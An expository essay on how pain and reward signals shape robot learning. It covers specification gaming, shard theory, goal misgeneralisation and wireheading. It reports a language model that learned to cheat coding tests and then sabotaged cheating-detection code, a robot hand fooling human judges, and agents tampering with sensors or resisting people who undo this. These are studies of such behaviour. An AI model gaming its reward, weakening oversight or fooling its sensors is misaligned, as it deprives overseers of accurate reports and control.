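Pain usually fades when the activity that caused it stops, so a harmful activity soon seems safe again to a robot that relies on its current pain signal. Maass tested how much a memory of pain helps, using simulated workers who lay floors and wear out their knees doing it.

Each floor layer starts at 16 and can work until 65. Once a year, the decision-making agent chooses a mix of eight types of working day. The best-paid days involve the most kneeling. Each body has its own resistance to wear, which the agent doesn't know and can't safely measure, because any test would add wear to the knee. The career ends when no available mix of work delivers at least half of a healthy worker's output.

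The agent keeps separate estimates of the pay and pain from each type of day, and chooses the best-paid mix whose expected pain stays below the ceiling. It expects no pain from a type of day it hasn't tried. When kneeling starts to hurt, the agent therefore moves to the best-paid work that hasn't yet hurt it, even if gentler work is available. If it remembers how much each type of work hurt, it gradually runs out of painful options to try and reaches the gentler ones.

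An agent without lasting memory keeps only the readings from its latest round of work. After it gives up kneeling, its estimate of the pain of kneeling falls back to zero, so kneeling again appears to be the best-paid painless option. Such an agent went back to the heavy work an average of 6.6 times in a career, while the agent with memory never went back.

Maass ran the same comparison on a simulated care robot that lifts patients and has to retire when its safety certification lapses:

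| What the agent uses | Floor layer works until age | Floor layer's career output | Care robot's service in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pain signal | 55.2 | 33.7 | 51.5 |
| Current signal, no lasting memory | 56.2 | 34.3 | 323.3 |
| Signal and memory | 59.6 | 36.1 | 289.1 |
| No signal, spares its body from the start | 61.5 | 34.4 | about 168 |

The figures for the floor layers are averages over 2,000 simulated bodies. The signal and memory together added 4.4 years of work, while the signal without lasting memory added only one year. That one-year gain is uncertain, because it fell as low as half a year depending on how the program broke ties between equally good options. An agent that forgot even its latest reading gained nothing, since it made every decision as though no work had ever hurt.

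With the signal and memory, 69.3% of the bodies worked longer and none stopped earlier. The rest would have reached 65 anyway, so they had no years to gain. Career output rose for about 77% of the bodies but fell for 23%.

With memory added to the signal, the care robot lasted 34.2 fewer months in service than with the signal alone, though still far longer than a robot with no signal. The care robot calculates the strain of every activity from its motor signals and a known table of loads, so it doesn't have to try an activity to know how much it strains the body. It therefore has little use for a record of past pain, which presumably interferes with better information about the present.

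Maass argues that a pain signal is worth having only if the individual can't predict the threat, can easily avoid it and would be badly harmed by ignoring it. The first condition didn't hold for a simulated rover, because its wear could be predicted directly from its load. Caution without a pain signal added 181.2 months to the rover's life, and the signal added only 14.6 more.

Maass then filed a prediction and built a fourth world to test it, a fleet of machines that met all three conditions. Each machine had one type of work it couldn't tolerate, and its third incident destroyed it. Policies trained with both the signal and the memory lost 15% of the machines, compared with 55% without the signal and 53% without the memory. This matched Maass's prediction that both would matter, but not the prediction that losses would be below 15%. With the default training settings, policies with both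 had a median loss of 38%.

The results for the knees depend on the comparison. The 4.4-year gain is relative to an agent that works at full effort and doesn't know which work is gentle. An agent that spared its knees from the first day lasted almost two years longer than the agent with pain and memory, though it produced less. When Maass trained policies on a whole population of bodies, the pain signal added only 0.65 years and slightly reduced output, because training had already taught the policies much of what an individual would otherwise learn through pain.

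A manufacturer with thousands of identical robots can find out how they wear and build that knowledge in, so a memory of pain should help most when a robot has an unusual body or an unfamiliar job. Whether it helps also depends on the job's rules. The simulated floor layers kneel more than real ones do, and when Maass capped their kneeling, the benefit turned into a loss.

### Why aversion outlasts its cause

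A memory that protects a robot from a lasting danger can also keep it away from a danger that no longer exists. Suppose the warehouse robot values the ramp at 1 and the corridor at 0. One day its cooling fan fails on the ramp, the motor overheats, and the robot receives a pain of −5. With the learning rate of 0.8 that Huang and Weng used in simulation, and ignoring later reward, the ramp's new value is

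0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−5) = −3.8

That night an engineer replaces the fan. The ramp is as good as it ever was, but its value in the robot's memory is still −3.8. SAIL chooses between actions with the softmax rule, which gives actions with higher values a higher probability but never rules any action out. For two options, the probability of choosing the ramp is

e^(ramp value/T) / (e^(ramp value/T) + e^(corridor value/T))

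T, called the temperature, sets how much the robot experiments and has nothing to do with heat. At a temperature of 1, the robot takes the ramp once in 46 choices on average. If it makes one such choice a day, it will probably take weeks to discover that the fan works.

The robot keeps underrating the ramp because it avoids it and so collects no new evidence about it. Just one good trip up the ramp would raise the ramp's value from −3.8 to 0.04, and the robot would then choose it about half the time. If the robot had overrated the ramp instead, it would have kept taking it and soon found the mistake.

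Repeated pain makes the warehouse robot's aversion to the ramp harder to reverse. After enough overheated trips, the ramp's value approaches −5, and the robot tries it about once in 150 choices. At a learning rate of 0.3, one good trip would then raise the value only to −3.2. The slower learning that helped SAIL remember its teacher's rewards would also make the robot's aversion last longer.

The stove robot's training procedure has a similar bias. It retrains its network only after touching a hot block, so picking up a block it believed was hot and finding it cold doesn't by itself lead to retraining. The robot also makes fewer random choices after each round of retraining, so it explores less the more often it touches hot blocks. After n rounds, it acts at random with probability e^(−0.3n), which is 74% after one round and about 5% after ten.

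Raising the temperature in the softmax rule would make the warehouse robot check the ramp more often. At a temperature of 10, where SAIL started, the robot would choose the ramp about 41% of the time. But it would do so even if nobody had replaced the fan, and its motor would then overheat on those trips. Keeping the chance of choosing the ramp at 2% is a sensible precaution until the fan is replaced.

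A better remedy is to give the robot another source of information. The engineer who replaces the fan could reset the ramp's value to 1, which is easy if the robot keeps its values in a table but much harder if they are spread over thousands of weights in a neural network. A sensor that measured the fan's speed would let the robot check the repair without climbing the ramp. The stove robot has a similar cue. It learned to associate heat with a red light, so it can return to a hotplate when the light goes out.

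The designer could also let painful memories fade, so that the ramp's value drifts back towards 1 and the robot eventually tries it again. This would work well if the pain came from a broken fan, which can be replaced. But the simulated floor layers without lasting memory likewise went back to kneeling 6.6 times, and their knees couldn't be replaced. How quickly an aversion should fade depends on whether its cause can go away, which the robot can't tell from the pain signal alone.

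## Whether a fixed signal gives a robot a fixed goal

An engineer who replaces a broken fan leaves the penalty for heat as it was, yet a robot that once overheated on the ramp and a robot that never did may behave differently for weeks. A designer could accept this and still expect both robots to have the same goal, on the following argument:

1. The designer wants X.
2. The built-in signal measures X.
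3. Learning makes the robot pursue whatever the signal measures.
4. So the robot pursues X.

A robot might be penalized for high motor temperatures to prevent motor damage. One could argue that because the robot learns to avoid the penalty, it has the goal of protecting its motor. The argument is valid, and its conclusion seems about right for some robots. For example, Disney's Olaf robot, which was trained with a heat penalty, levels its head before its neck motors get too hot.

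The premise that the designer wants X is a simplification. The designer wants parcels delivered upstairs, nobody hurt and a motor that lasts long enough to pay for itself, but would sacrifice the motor to stop a runaway cart. Leaving the robot on its charger would protect the motor but deliver no parcels. The argument can still work if it is limited to one part of what the designer wants at a time, such as keeping the motor cool on ordinary deliveries. The other two premises have more serious problems.

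### A vacuum cleaner that drove backwards

Someone connected a neural network to a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, to teach it to get around without bumping into things. The reward scheme encouraged speed and discouraged hitting the bumper sensors. The robot "learnt to drive backwards, because there are no bumpers on the back".

This much-repeated story appears in *Specification Gaming Examples*, a list of cases in which a system met the letter of its objective but not its intent. The list gives a tweet by a user called Custard Smingleigh as the original source and credits a Tumblr blog for passing it on. The number in the tweet's address encodes the time of posting, 8 November 2018. The entry links to no paper or video, so the case rests on one person's short description of a home experiment, which leaves out the size of the rewards, the design of the network and the length of the training.

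A robot penalised for bumping into things could plausibly learn to drive backwards. Suppose it has bumpers only at the front, earns 1 point for every metre it drives, loses 5 whenever something presses a bumper, and runs into furniture every 4 metres. Driving forwards, it earns 4 points and loses 5 over each stretch, a net loss of 1. Driving backwards, it hits the furniture just as often but keeps all 4 points. A learner that sometimes tries reversing will soon prefer it, without any understanding of bumpers.

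Before training, the signal measured collisions fairly well because the robot mostly drove forwards. Training changed how the robot drove, and the signal stopped measuring collisions. A designer can therefore check a signal against the robot's present behaviour, find nothing wrong, and still get a bad result, because training reinforces whatever behaviour improves the signal, including behaviour that nobody has checked.

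Peter Vamplew's Lego robot is a better documented case of reversing. *Lego Mindstorms Robots as a Platform for Teaching Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, 2004) describes running a learning algorithm on board the robot and giving it two tasks. According to *Specification Gaming Examples*, the robot could turn left, turn right or go forward, and it earned reward for staying on a track. It learned to alternate left and right turns, which moved it backwards along a straight section, so it never had to follow the path around a curve. A bumper on the back would fix the vacuum cleaner, but no extra sensor would fix the Lego robot, because its reward correctly measured whether it was on the track but didn't depend on its progress along it.

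A person's approval can also fail as a measure. The same list describes a robot hand that learned from human judgements of whether it had grasped an object. The hand moved between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp to the person judging. A designer who makes praise a built-in reward therefore rewards the robot for whatever looks good to the people watching.

### Why a designer may want the signal to differ from the goal

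After a few such failures, a designer might look for a signal that measures the purpose exactly. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, gave a reason to think that this isn't always the best signal to build in. They separate the reward, which the agent learns from, from fitness, a score for the agent's whole life that the agent never receives. If h is the history of everything an agent does while it learns from a reward function r, and F(h) is the fitness of that history, the best reward function is

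the r that gives the highest average F(h)

where the average runs over all the environments the agent might find itself in. F can stand for reproductive success or for a designer's purpose. Nothing in the definition requires r to resemble F.

*Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) describes one of their simulations. For the first half of their lives, the agents could move about and act, but nothing they did could raise their fitness. In the second half, actions that raised fitness became available, and these depended on simpler skills. The best reward function gave the agents reward for practising the simpler skills in "childhood", before those skills could raise fitness. As adults, these agents raised their fitness sooner than agents that had to learn the whole sequence of skills from scratch.

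An agent's limited abilities can be another reason to give it a substitute reward. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis distinguish the choice of an agent's internal reward from the designer's own goals, and argue that a well-chosen internal reward can improve a limited agent's performance.

For example, suppose the warehouse robot's motor costs the equivalent of 500 points to replace and lasts for 200 hot climbs, so each hot climb uses up 2.5 points' worth of motor. A robot that plans 30 seconds ahead counts only the 4 points for the parcel, because the breakdown is months away. If the designer deducts 500 points when the motor fails, which matches the actual loss, the robot will keep climbing until it is too late to save the motor. If the designer instead deducts 2.5 points for every hot climb, the robot will take the corridor whenever doing so loses less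 than 2.5 points' worth of time. Penalising every hot climb therefore protects the motor better, even though the designer doesn't mind a climb that does no immediate harm.

So a competent designer may deliberately make the second premise false. If learning then makes the robot pursue what the signal measures, the robot ends up with a goal its designer never had. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy identify this as a general source of misalignment, because people's beliefs about how to reach their goals get into the reward functions they write, which then mix ends with means. If the warehouse robot is fitted with a motor that runs safely at 130 degrees, the 2.5-point penalty no longer serves a purpose, but a robot that still learns from it will keep giving up deliveries to avoid it.

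### Signals that selection chose

Simulated evolution can also produce the signal, so nobody has to decide what it measures. Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, asked whether organisms could learn with natural selection as their only feedback. Their simulated organisms inherited two neural networks. One rated the organism's situation and stayed fixed. The other chose actions and learned, during the organism's life, to raise those ratings. Evolution therefore shaped both the built-in signal and the starting behaviour.

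Ackley and Littman found that learning and evolution together did better than either alone at producing populations that survived to the end of the run, in a world that also contained organisms without these abilities. But an organism whose inherited ratings were wrong would have learned to do the wrong thing, and only its death or lack of offspring could correct the ratings. Batali and Grundy (1996) address the same dependence in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, arguing that learning helps an animal only if the animal has an innate way to evaluate how its actions affect its fitness, such as pain at damage, and that this evaluation must evolve along with the behaviour being evaluated.

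Acerbi and Parisi (2007), in *The Evolution of Pain*, evolved the pain signal itself. They began with 100 simulated organisms that each looked for food for 500 time steps. At unpredictable moments, an organism's body was damaged for 20 steps, and a pain input to its neural network changed from 0 to 1 until the damage ended. Eating added 1 to its fitness, and each step it moved while in pain subtracted 2. The 20 fittest organisms each had five offspring, whose network connections occasionally mutated.

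After 1,000 generations, the organisms stood still in 90% of the steps with a pain signal, but in only about 15% of all steps, roughly the share in which they were in pain. (The paper gives the chance of damage as 0.01% per step, but at that rate only about one organism in twenty would ever be hurt. A chance of 1% fits the results.) The connection from the pain input to movement speed had become strongly negative. The connection to turning stayed around zero, as expected, since turning on the spot carried no penalty.

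In a second simulation, random noise made the pain signal almost useless at first. A new gene set how much noise the body added to the signal, on a scale from 0 to 1, and every organism began with a value between 0.9 and 1. Within about 200 generations, the average fell below 0.1. The organisms ended up about as fit as in the first simulation, but took somewhat longer because the signal and the response to it had to evolve together.

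Selection here made the signal more accurate without any designer tuning it, but it did not discover what was bad for the organisms. Although Acerbi and Parisi describe rest as speeding up recovery, the damage in the simulation lasts 20 steps whatever the organism does, and moving is harmful only because the scoring rule deducts 2 points for it. The organisms also do not aim at a high score, even though they were selected for one. They never receive the score, and they evolved a reflex, a connection that stops them moving.

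### One history of burns, three goals

Even if a signal measured exactly what the designer cared about, the robot would still have to learn the right goal from it. Suppose the warehouse robot has overheated ten times, always in the boiler room, where the air is at 45 degrees, and now takes routes that bypass it. Each time, the heat damaged the motor's insulation and the thermometer read more than 90 degrees. The robot's history therefore fits at least three goals: to keep the motor intact, to keep the reading low, and to stay away from the boiler room.

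More burns in the same place wouldn't help anyone decide between them, because each would again be damage, a high reading and the boiler room all at once. New situations can separate them:

| Later situation | Keep the motor intact | Keep the reading low | Stay away from the boiler room |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boiler is off and its room is cool | goes in | goes in | stays out |
| Another room is just as hot | stays out | stays out | goes in |
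| The boiler is on, but a loose thermometer reads 40 degrees | stays out | goes in | stays out |
| Cool water in an aisle is deep enough to ruin the motor | stays out | goes in | goes in |

These predictions assume that the robot knows what is going on. Even a robot that wanted to keep its motor intact would drive into the boiler room with a loose thermometer if it believed the reading, and an observer could wrongly conclude that it didn't care about the motor. To test its goal, an engineer would have to give it independent evidence of the motor's heat, such as the rising resistance of the winding, and make sure it could use that evidence.

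Sometimes an engineer can rule out a goal by looking at what the robot senses. The walking policy that Ségas and colleagues trained for the Go2 can't have the goal of keeping a temperature reading low, because it never receives one.

The robot with the mock stove allowed a more direct test. Junge and colleagues mapped where the network predicted heat in unfamiliar scenes, and the results rule out that it had merely learned to avoid one part of the table. The map doesn't show whether the network had learned to respond to heat or to red lights.

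### Reward as the cause of a habit

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, disputed the third premise in 2022. Textbooks often describe a reinforcement learner as an agent that tries to maximise reward. In Turner's view, this confuses reward's effect on the learner with the learner's goal. Reward strengthens the computations that led to it, and those computations may have been directed at something other than reward.

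His argument is easiest to follow for policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly. In the simplest of them, each action leads to this update:

change in weights = learning rate × reward × the direction that makes the action more likely

Suppose the robot chooses between ramp and corridor with equal probability, takes the ramp and gets a reward of −5. With one adjustable preference for each route and a learning rate of 0.1, the chance that it takes the ramp next time falls from 50% to about 38%. The learning algorithm uses the −5 only to adjust these preferences. The updated policy has a weaker tendency to take the ramp, but it needn't contain any representation of reward, pain or the number −5.

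Turner calls a system a reward optimiser if it reliably chooses getting the reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting the reward. A trainer might reward a robot for putting rubbish in a bin. As the robot does this, its network is presumably processing information about rubbish, bins and the movements of its gripper, so the reward strengthens those computations. If the robot later learns that a number in a computer goes up whenever it bins something, it has no particular reason to pursue that number, because its training didn't strengthen a tendency to act for the number's sake.

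Turner rejects the argument that, since training selects for policies that get a lot of reward, it should produce policies that aim at reward. By the same reasoning, evolution should have produced animals that aim to have many descendants, since it selected them for that. But most animals have no idea of descendants, and people, who do, often use contraception. Training also selects just as strongly for anything that always goes with the reward. If the robot gets reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object in the room, policies that seek red objects score exactly as well as policies that seek reward.

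Another reply is that some learning algorithms have been proven to converge on the policy with the highest reward. Turner points out that these proofs assume the learner tries every action repeatedly. A robot in the real world could not do this safely, because the actions would include driving off the loading dock.

### Shard theory

With Quintin Pope, Turner developed this into an account of where values come from, called shard theory. A shard is a learned influence on decisions that becomes active in certain situations. The theory starts with innate reward circuits in the brain that respond to crude events, such as sugar on the tongue. When a baby drinks juice, the sugar triggers reward, which strengthens whatever led to the drink, such as reaching for a pouch in view. The resulting shard is close to a reflex at first. As the baby learns to predict more of the world, the shard can favour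 longer plans, such as going to the room where the juice is. By then the child wants juice, even though the reward circuit detects only sugar.

On this account, a person has many such influences, which formed in different situations and can conflict. A fixed signal doesn't lead to a fixed goal, because what it strengthens depends on what the learner was perceiving and doing when the signal came. Two warehouse robots with the same penalty for heat could come to avoid different things. One might avoid boiler rooms and the other heavy parcels. If both later learned to plan, they might plan to avoid those things rather than heat itself.

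Shard theory fits the observation that people care about friends and dogs rather than about activity in their reward circuits. It is much less useful for predicting what a particular robot will value. In the boiler room, a shard could form around the high reading, the damage or the room itself, and an engineer can't yet use the theory to predict which.

### Planners and other objections

Turner's argument fits a policy that has stopped computing reward. It fits badly with a machine that uses a cost to choose its actions, such as LeCun's planner. That planner chooses actions to keep its predicted cost low, so low predicted cost is clearly a goal. Turner accepts some cases of this kind, including AIXI, an idealised mathematical agent that searches for the actions with the most reward. He suspects that whether a system optimises reward depends on how much of its computation goes into searching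 while it acts. His critics reply that planning is a major approach in reinforcement learning, so these cases are too important to treat as exceptions.

The critics seem right about planners, but this supports less of the four-step argument than one might hope. A planner minimises the cost that its world model and critic predict, and both are learned from experience. After the fan breaks once, a planner with a pessimistic critic may avoid the ramp even though the true cost there has returned to normal. What the cost is about also depends on the world model. If the model predicts the motor's temperature, the planner will choose plans that keep the motor cool. If the model predicts the thermometer's output, the planner will choose plans that keep that output low, which could include interfering with the sensor. And once LeCun's agent has trained a fast policy to copy its planner, it can act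 without using the cost, so Turner's case applies again.

Robots like SAIL fall somewhere in between. They don't plan, but they compare actions using learned forecasts of reward, so reward seems to have something to do with their aims. SAIL acts on the stored forecast, though, so it can pass up a larger reward when the forecast is out of date.

A different objection is that varied training could teach a robot to seek the signal itself. A robot that overheats only in the boiler room can learn to avoid the room, but that rule is useless to one that overheats on ramps, in sunlight, under heavy loads and behind jammed wheels. The only thing all these occasions share is the signal. Turner grants that a broad range of tasks could strengthen reward-seeking in this way, though it also strengthens competence at each task. Faulty sensors make the problem worse, because the penalty depends on the thermometer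 reading even when it is wrong. Over enough such cases, training favours a robot that keeps the reading low over one that keeps the motor intact, which is the opposite of what the designer wanted from varied experience.

The human case also poses a difficulty for Turner. He thinks most people who weren't very hungry would choose the pleasure of eating pizza, without the pizza, over eating it without the pleasure. He concludes that people care somewhat about the experience of reward, among other things.

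Turner has also withdrawn one of his original arguments. In 2022 he argued that a learner has not yet learned about reward early in training, so reward can't strengthen thoughts about reward until other values are in place. That may hold for a robot that starts from random weights, but a language model has been trained on text about reward before its reinforcement learning begins, so it already has thoughts about reward that training can strengthen. Turner now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did then, but he still predicts that ordinary training won't produce it unprompted. A system would count against this prediction only if it chose reward over completing the task more than 70% of the time across varied situations, and did so by trying to influence the reward signal itself.

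### Goals that generalise wrongly

Researchers have produced robust cases of learners that pursue the wrong goal after training with a correct reward. In the best-known example, published in 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a video game that rewarded it for reaching a coin, which was always at the far right of the level during training. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level. It jumped over obstacles as skilfully as before, but it was pursuing the wrong goal. Placing the coin randomly in even a few of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

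In the same year, a DeepMind team led by Rohin Shah gave an example of self-protection. An agent in a grid world collected apples and lost points when monsters attacked it. It could also pick up shields, each of which absorbed one attack and removed the monster. Training episodes were short, so monsters were present most of the time and shields were nearly always worth having. In longer episodes the monsters ran out, but agents trained on short episodes kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. The penalty measured attacks accurately, but the agents had learned to want protection and still sought it when they no longer needed it.

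These agents were small networks in simple games. A 2025 result from Anthropic, an AI company, suggests that more capable learners bring another complication, even if they might work out what a reward is for. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a language model on programming tasks whose automatic tests it could pass by cheating. When the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. When asked to work on code for detecting such cheating, it tried to weaken the code in 12% of cases. The researchers then repeated the training with an instruction saying that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still learned to cheat, but most of the other misbehaviour disappeared.

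Both runs gave the same reward for the same behaviour, but the model acted under a different description of that behaviour in each, and this changed how the training affected its conduct elsewhere. A small robot policy has no such descriptions. But if a robot runs on a language model, its designer could know the reward function, watch every training episode, and still be wrong about what the robot had learned to pursue.

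### Values as learned predictions

A robot's values might lie in what it learns from the signal rather than in the signal itself. Sotala proposes something similar about people. The brain's reward circuits respond to things like food, tissue damage and emotions. From their responses, the brain learns to forecast reward, as a critic does. It also forms concepts that group situations by how they lead to reward. Sotala suggests that human values are such concepts, and that they carry the forecast as affect, the pleasant or unpleasant feeling that comes with thinking of something.

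He finds some support in a program that DeepMind trained to play Atari games. Its network's internal descriptions grouped screens by expected score, even when that meant grouping screens that looked different or separating ones that looked alike. People's feelings also spread the way a critic's forecasts do. Someone who has been assaulted on a street may come to fear the thought of walking there, and someone afraid of snakes may start to dread invitations that could lead to a zoo.

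Under the proposal, a value is intrinsic if it keeps its appeal even when its link to the original reward is cut, and instrumental if it does not. For example, juice would be an intrinsic value for a child who still wanted it after losing all sense of sweetness.

This test is too broad for robots. A robot with frozen weights keeps avoiding the ramp after an engineer removes the heat penalty. The test would count this avoidance as an intrinsic value, although it is only a habit that can no longer change.

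Sotala mentions a rat experiment that suggests a better test. Rats normally dislike an intensely salty taste. When they are short of salt, they start to want it even before they have tasted it in that condition, so they can't be repeating a habit that reward built up. Something in them recalculates the value of salt from the body's current state. A robot would be doing something similar if it avoided the ramp when its motor was warm, took it when the motor was cold, and did the right thing the first time it met each case.

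Sotala says his framework isn't yet specific enough to make new predictions and doesn't fully explain why people act against their own higher-order desires. He also concentrates on what people like rather than what they merely feel driven to get, and this is the hardest part to carry over to a machine. A robot's critic can supply the forecast, and its network can supply concepts that group situations by their value, but Sotala defines affect as something a person experiences.

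## Whether the signals can stay fixed

Even if nobody edits the line of code that penalizes the warehouse robot for a motor above 60 degrees, what that line measures can change. If the thermometer works loose and hangs in the air beside the motor, the code penalizes the robot for warm air. The robot's goals can change too, as when a robot that has overheated in the boiler room starts to avoid the room itself. An engineer who checked only the code would find neither change.

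Designers who make a signal unchangeable usually hope that its meaning and the robot's goals will stay fixed too. LeCun's intrinsic cost is a good test of that hope because he firmly rules out changes to this cost.

### Why LeCun wants an immutable cost

In LeCun's proposed agent, the critic learns but the intrinsic cost stays fixed. He fixes the cost to prevent "behavioral collapse or an uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors", a phrase from his paper that Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, quotes in *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023).

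He doesn't describe how a collapse would happen, but it could happen because the agent learns to lower its cost. If learning could also change the cost function, the quickest way to lower the cost would be to set every weight to zero. All states would then be equally good, and the agent would have no reason to do anything. Drift would be slower. If the weight for heat started at 2 and fell by 1% after each trip, it would be about 0.73 after a hundred trips, and the robot would be overheating its motor on climbs it used to refuse.

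A fixed cost also gives the critic a standard to learn from. If a failed fan has led the critic to forecast too high a cost for the ramp, one trip after the repair produces the true cost, and the forecast improves. If the cost had changed to match the critic's forecast in the meantime, that trip would not have corrected the error.

So LeCun has a good reason to prevent learning from changing the cost function. But his agent has a configurator that can reweight the cost for different tasks, and if the configurator learns, its changes to the weights could bring the drift back.

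### A fixed rule with changing inputs

The intrinsic cost takes as input a description of the world, rather than the camera image or thermometer reading itself. This description comes from the agent's perception module or, for future states, from its world model. Both modules learn, and in the discussion below his post, Byrnes asked how an immutable module was supposed to work if its input keeps changing.

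Suppose the warehouse robot describes each moment with 256 numbers, and number 17 tracks the motor's temperature. The fixed cost rises whenever number 17 is above 0.6. After more training, number 17 tracks how full the shelves are, and number 40 tracks the motor's temperature. The world model predicts as well as before, because it doesn't matter which number tracks which fact as long as perception and prediction use the same assignment. But the fixed cost still depends on number 17, so the robot now avoids full shelves and ignores its motor's temperature. A real network would probably change more gradually, which would make the problem harder to notice.

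One reply is to connect the built-in signal directly to the thermometer. This works for the present, but a planner must also evaluate future states, which a thermometer can't measure. The robot would need a translator that turns its description of a predicted state into degrees. The translator would have to keep learning as the descriptions changed, but the robot could check it against the real thermometer every second. The same check works for current and battery charge, but not for a person's approval, which no instrument can measure.

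The designer could also freeze the perception module, but then the robot could never learn to recognise a new kind of trolley.

A commenter on Byrnes's post suggested another solution. The commenter regarded immutability as very slow learning, since engineers can revise an "immutable" module between versions of the robot. The world model could learn slowly too, so that the cost, the critic and the people supervising the robot all keep up with it. The commenter thought the most abstract parts of the world model might have to stay nearly the same for five years at a time. That would probably suit a parcel robot, but it would severely restrict LeCun's agent, which is meant to keep learning about the world. The commenter also concedes much of the objection, because the fixed cost keeps its meaning only if the rest of the agent hardly changes.

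Even with stable descriptions, an agent can find inputs that a fixed rule misjudges. Byrnes imagines an AI whose intrinsic cost includes a frozen network that recognises happy people. Films of happy people score well, so the AI starts making its own, and it discovers that certain odd textures score better than any real person does. Freezing the network makes this worse in one respect, because the network can't learn to score the textures correctly.

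An agent can also learn goals that lead it to act against a signal that works as designed. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), Byrnes gives the example of people who avoid an addictive drug. Their innate reward circuits would respond strongly to it, but they have learned to expect that taking it would be bad, and they act on that expectation. Some people with an opioid addiction go further and change their own reward signal to suit a learned goal, by taking naltrexone to block the drug's effect. Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) that AIs capable of open-ended learning will bring further problems of this sort.

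A robot with a learned goal of delivering parcels could likewise come to treat its heat penalty as an obstacle. Hard-wiring the penalty would stop the robot from editing the code, but a robot with an arm could still interfere with the thermometer.

### The shutter and the thermometer

Signal tampering, also called wireheading, means changing a reading or a reward without changing the condition it represents. It can closely resemble ordinary self-protection. Suppose a stray laser beam, which can destroy a camera's sensor, hits the warehouse robot's camera. The robot closes a shutter, which lowers the light signal and protects the camera. Later its motor reaches 100 degrees, and the robot slides insulation between the motor and the thermometer. This lowers the heat signal, but the motor continues to overheat.

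In both cases the robot put a barrier in front of a sensor and its pain signal fell. The shutter helped because the camera was both the sensor and the part in danger, but the insulation shielded only the thermometer, which was never at risk.

Whether closing the shutter counts as tampering depends on what the light signal is for. The glare penalty described earlier stood for the robot's inability to see where it was going. Closing the shutter blacks out the image, which reduces the penalty to zero even though the robot still can't see. If the signal is meant to track whether the robot can see, closing the shutter while driving is also tampering, and it could hurt someone.

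To prefer cooling the motor to fooling the thermometer, the robot needs a world model that keeps the motor's temperature separate from the reading. It has to know which actions affect which of them. And its cost has to apply to the motor's temperature. With the earlier heat cost of (T − 60)/30, two planners would rate the robot's options as follows:

| Action | Predicted reading | Predicted motor temperature | Cost based on the reading | Cost based on the motor |
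|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insulate the thermometer | 40 °C | 100 °C | 0 | 1.33 |
| Rest until the motor cools | 70 °C | 70 °C | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Both planners predict equally well what insulating the thermometer does, but they score plans differently. The one that scores plans by the thermometer's reading insulates the thermometer, while the one that scores them by the motor's actual temperature lets the motor rest.

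The robot must also score a plan by what it now predicts will happen. If it scored the plan by what it would believe afterwards, it could insulate the thermometer, read 40 degrees, and count the motor as cool.

A robot can observe its motor's temperature only through sensors, so it needs more than one source of evidence. The resistance of copper rises by about 0.4% per degree, so a winding that measures 0.5 ohms at 20 degrees measures about 0.66 at 100. If the thermometer reads 40 degrees when the winding measures 0.66 ohms, the two readings conflict. The robot could interfere with the resistance measurement too, but each independent sensor makes a consistent deception harder. An easier option for a simple robot is to bury the thermometer inside the winding, where the arm can't reach it.

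### Agents that control their own inputs

The formal work on tampering mostly concerns idealised agents. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) gives such agents a "delusion box", which can replace anything they observe with anything they choose. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2013) calls this a precise analogy to a 1954 experiment in which a rat pressed a bar to send current into the reward centre of its brain.

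Ring and Orseau's first agent maximises a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. Let p be the probability it gives to the existence of a delusion box, and r the average reward it expects if there is a box and it doesn't use it. Using the box is worth more than p per step, since a real box guarantees a reward of 1. Not using it is worth at most

p × r + (1 − p) × 1

The agent will therefore use the box, at the latest, once

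p > 1/(2 − r)

If honest work earns 0.5 on average, the agent turns to the box by the time it is two-thirds sure the box exists. If honest work earns 0.9, it may wait until it is 91% sure.

An agent whose goal is defined by what it observes does the same, programming the box to show it the goal. The V-JEPA 2 planner has a similar weakness in principle, because it compares compact descriptions of images. A photograph of the finished task, held in front of the camera, could produce nearly the same description as the goal picture. An agent that tries to predict its inputs correctly uses the box to make them predictable. Only an agent that seeks knowledge of its environment has a reason to leave the box alone, since it learns nothing about the world outside from observations it has made up. But an agent that only wants knowledge has no particular reason to keep its motors cool or deliver parcels.

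Ring and Orseau then let the environment alter the agent's program. A reward-maximising agent with a delusion box already has full reward, so the only thing it can lose is the program that keeps the box running. They argue that, in a simplified case, its best behaviour is the same as that of an agent whose only task is to survive. So a robot given a penalty meant to protect its motor could end up protecting its code.

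These agents can't be built because they aren't computable. Ring and Orseau present most of their results as "statements" supported by "arguments" rather than as theorems. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2020) accepts their conclusion about AIXI, the idealised agent mentioned earlier, and looks for changes to the design that would avoid it.

In 2022, Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne extended the argument to advanced agents that have to learn where their reward comes from. A warehouse robot's whole history might fit two hypotheses: that the penalty depends on the motor's temperature, or that it depends on the thermometer's output. The robot can test them by insulating the thermometer for a second. The penalty is computed from the output, so the test will support the second hypothesis. A robot that wants to minimise the penalty then has a reason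 to take control of the output and to keep people from undoing this.

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne assume that the agent is at least as good as a person at thinking of hypotheses, plans rationally under uncertainty, and has no strong initial bias towards the hypothesis its designer prefers. They also assume that the agent loses little by running the test, that a successful intervention is possible, and that the agent can beat anyone who tries to stop it. Few of these assumptions hold for a robot that carries parcels.

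The assumption about bias can be challenged even for an advanced agent, because a designer who applies the cost to the modelled motor temperature builds in just such a bias. Turner makes the more fundamental objection that reward can shape a learner without becoming its goal. A robot that cares about its motor could run the same test and conclude only that it is easy to make a thermometer give false readings. The test shows what causes the penalty, but that gives an agent a reason to tamper only if it was already trying to minimise the penalty.

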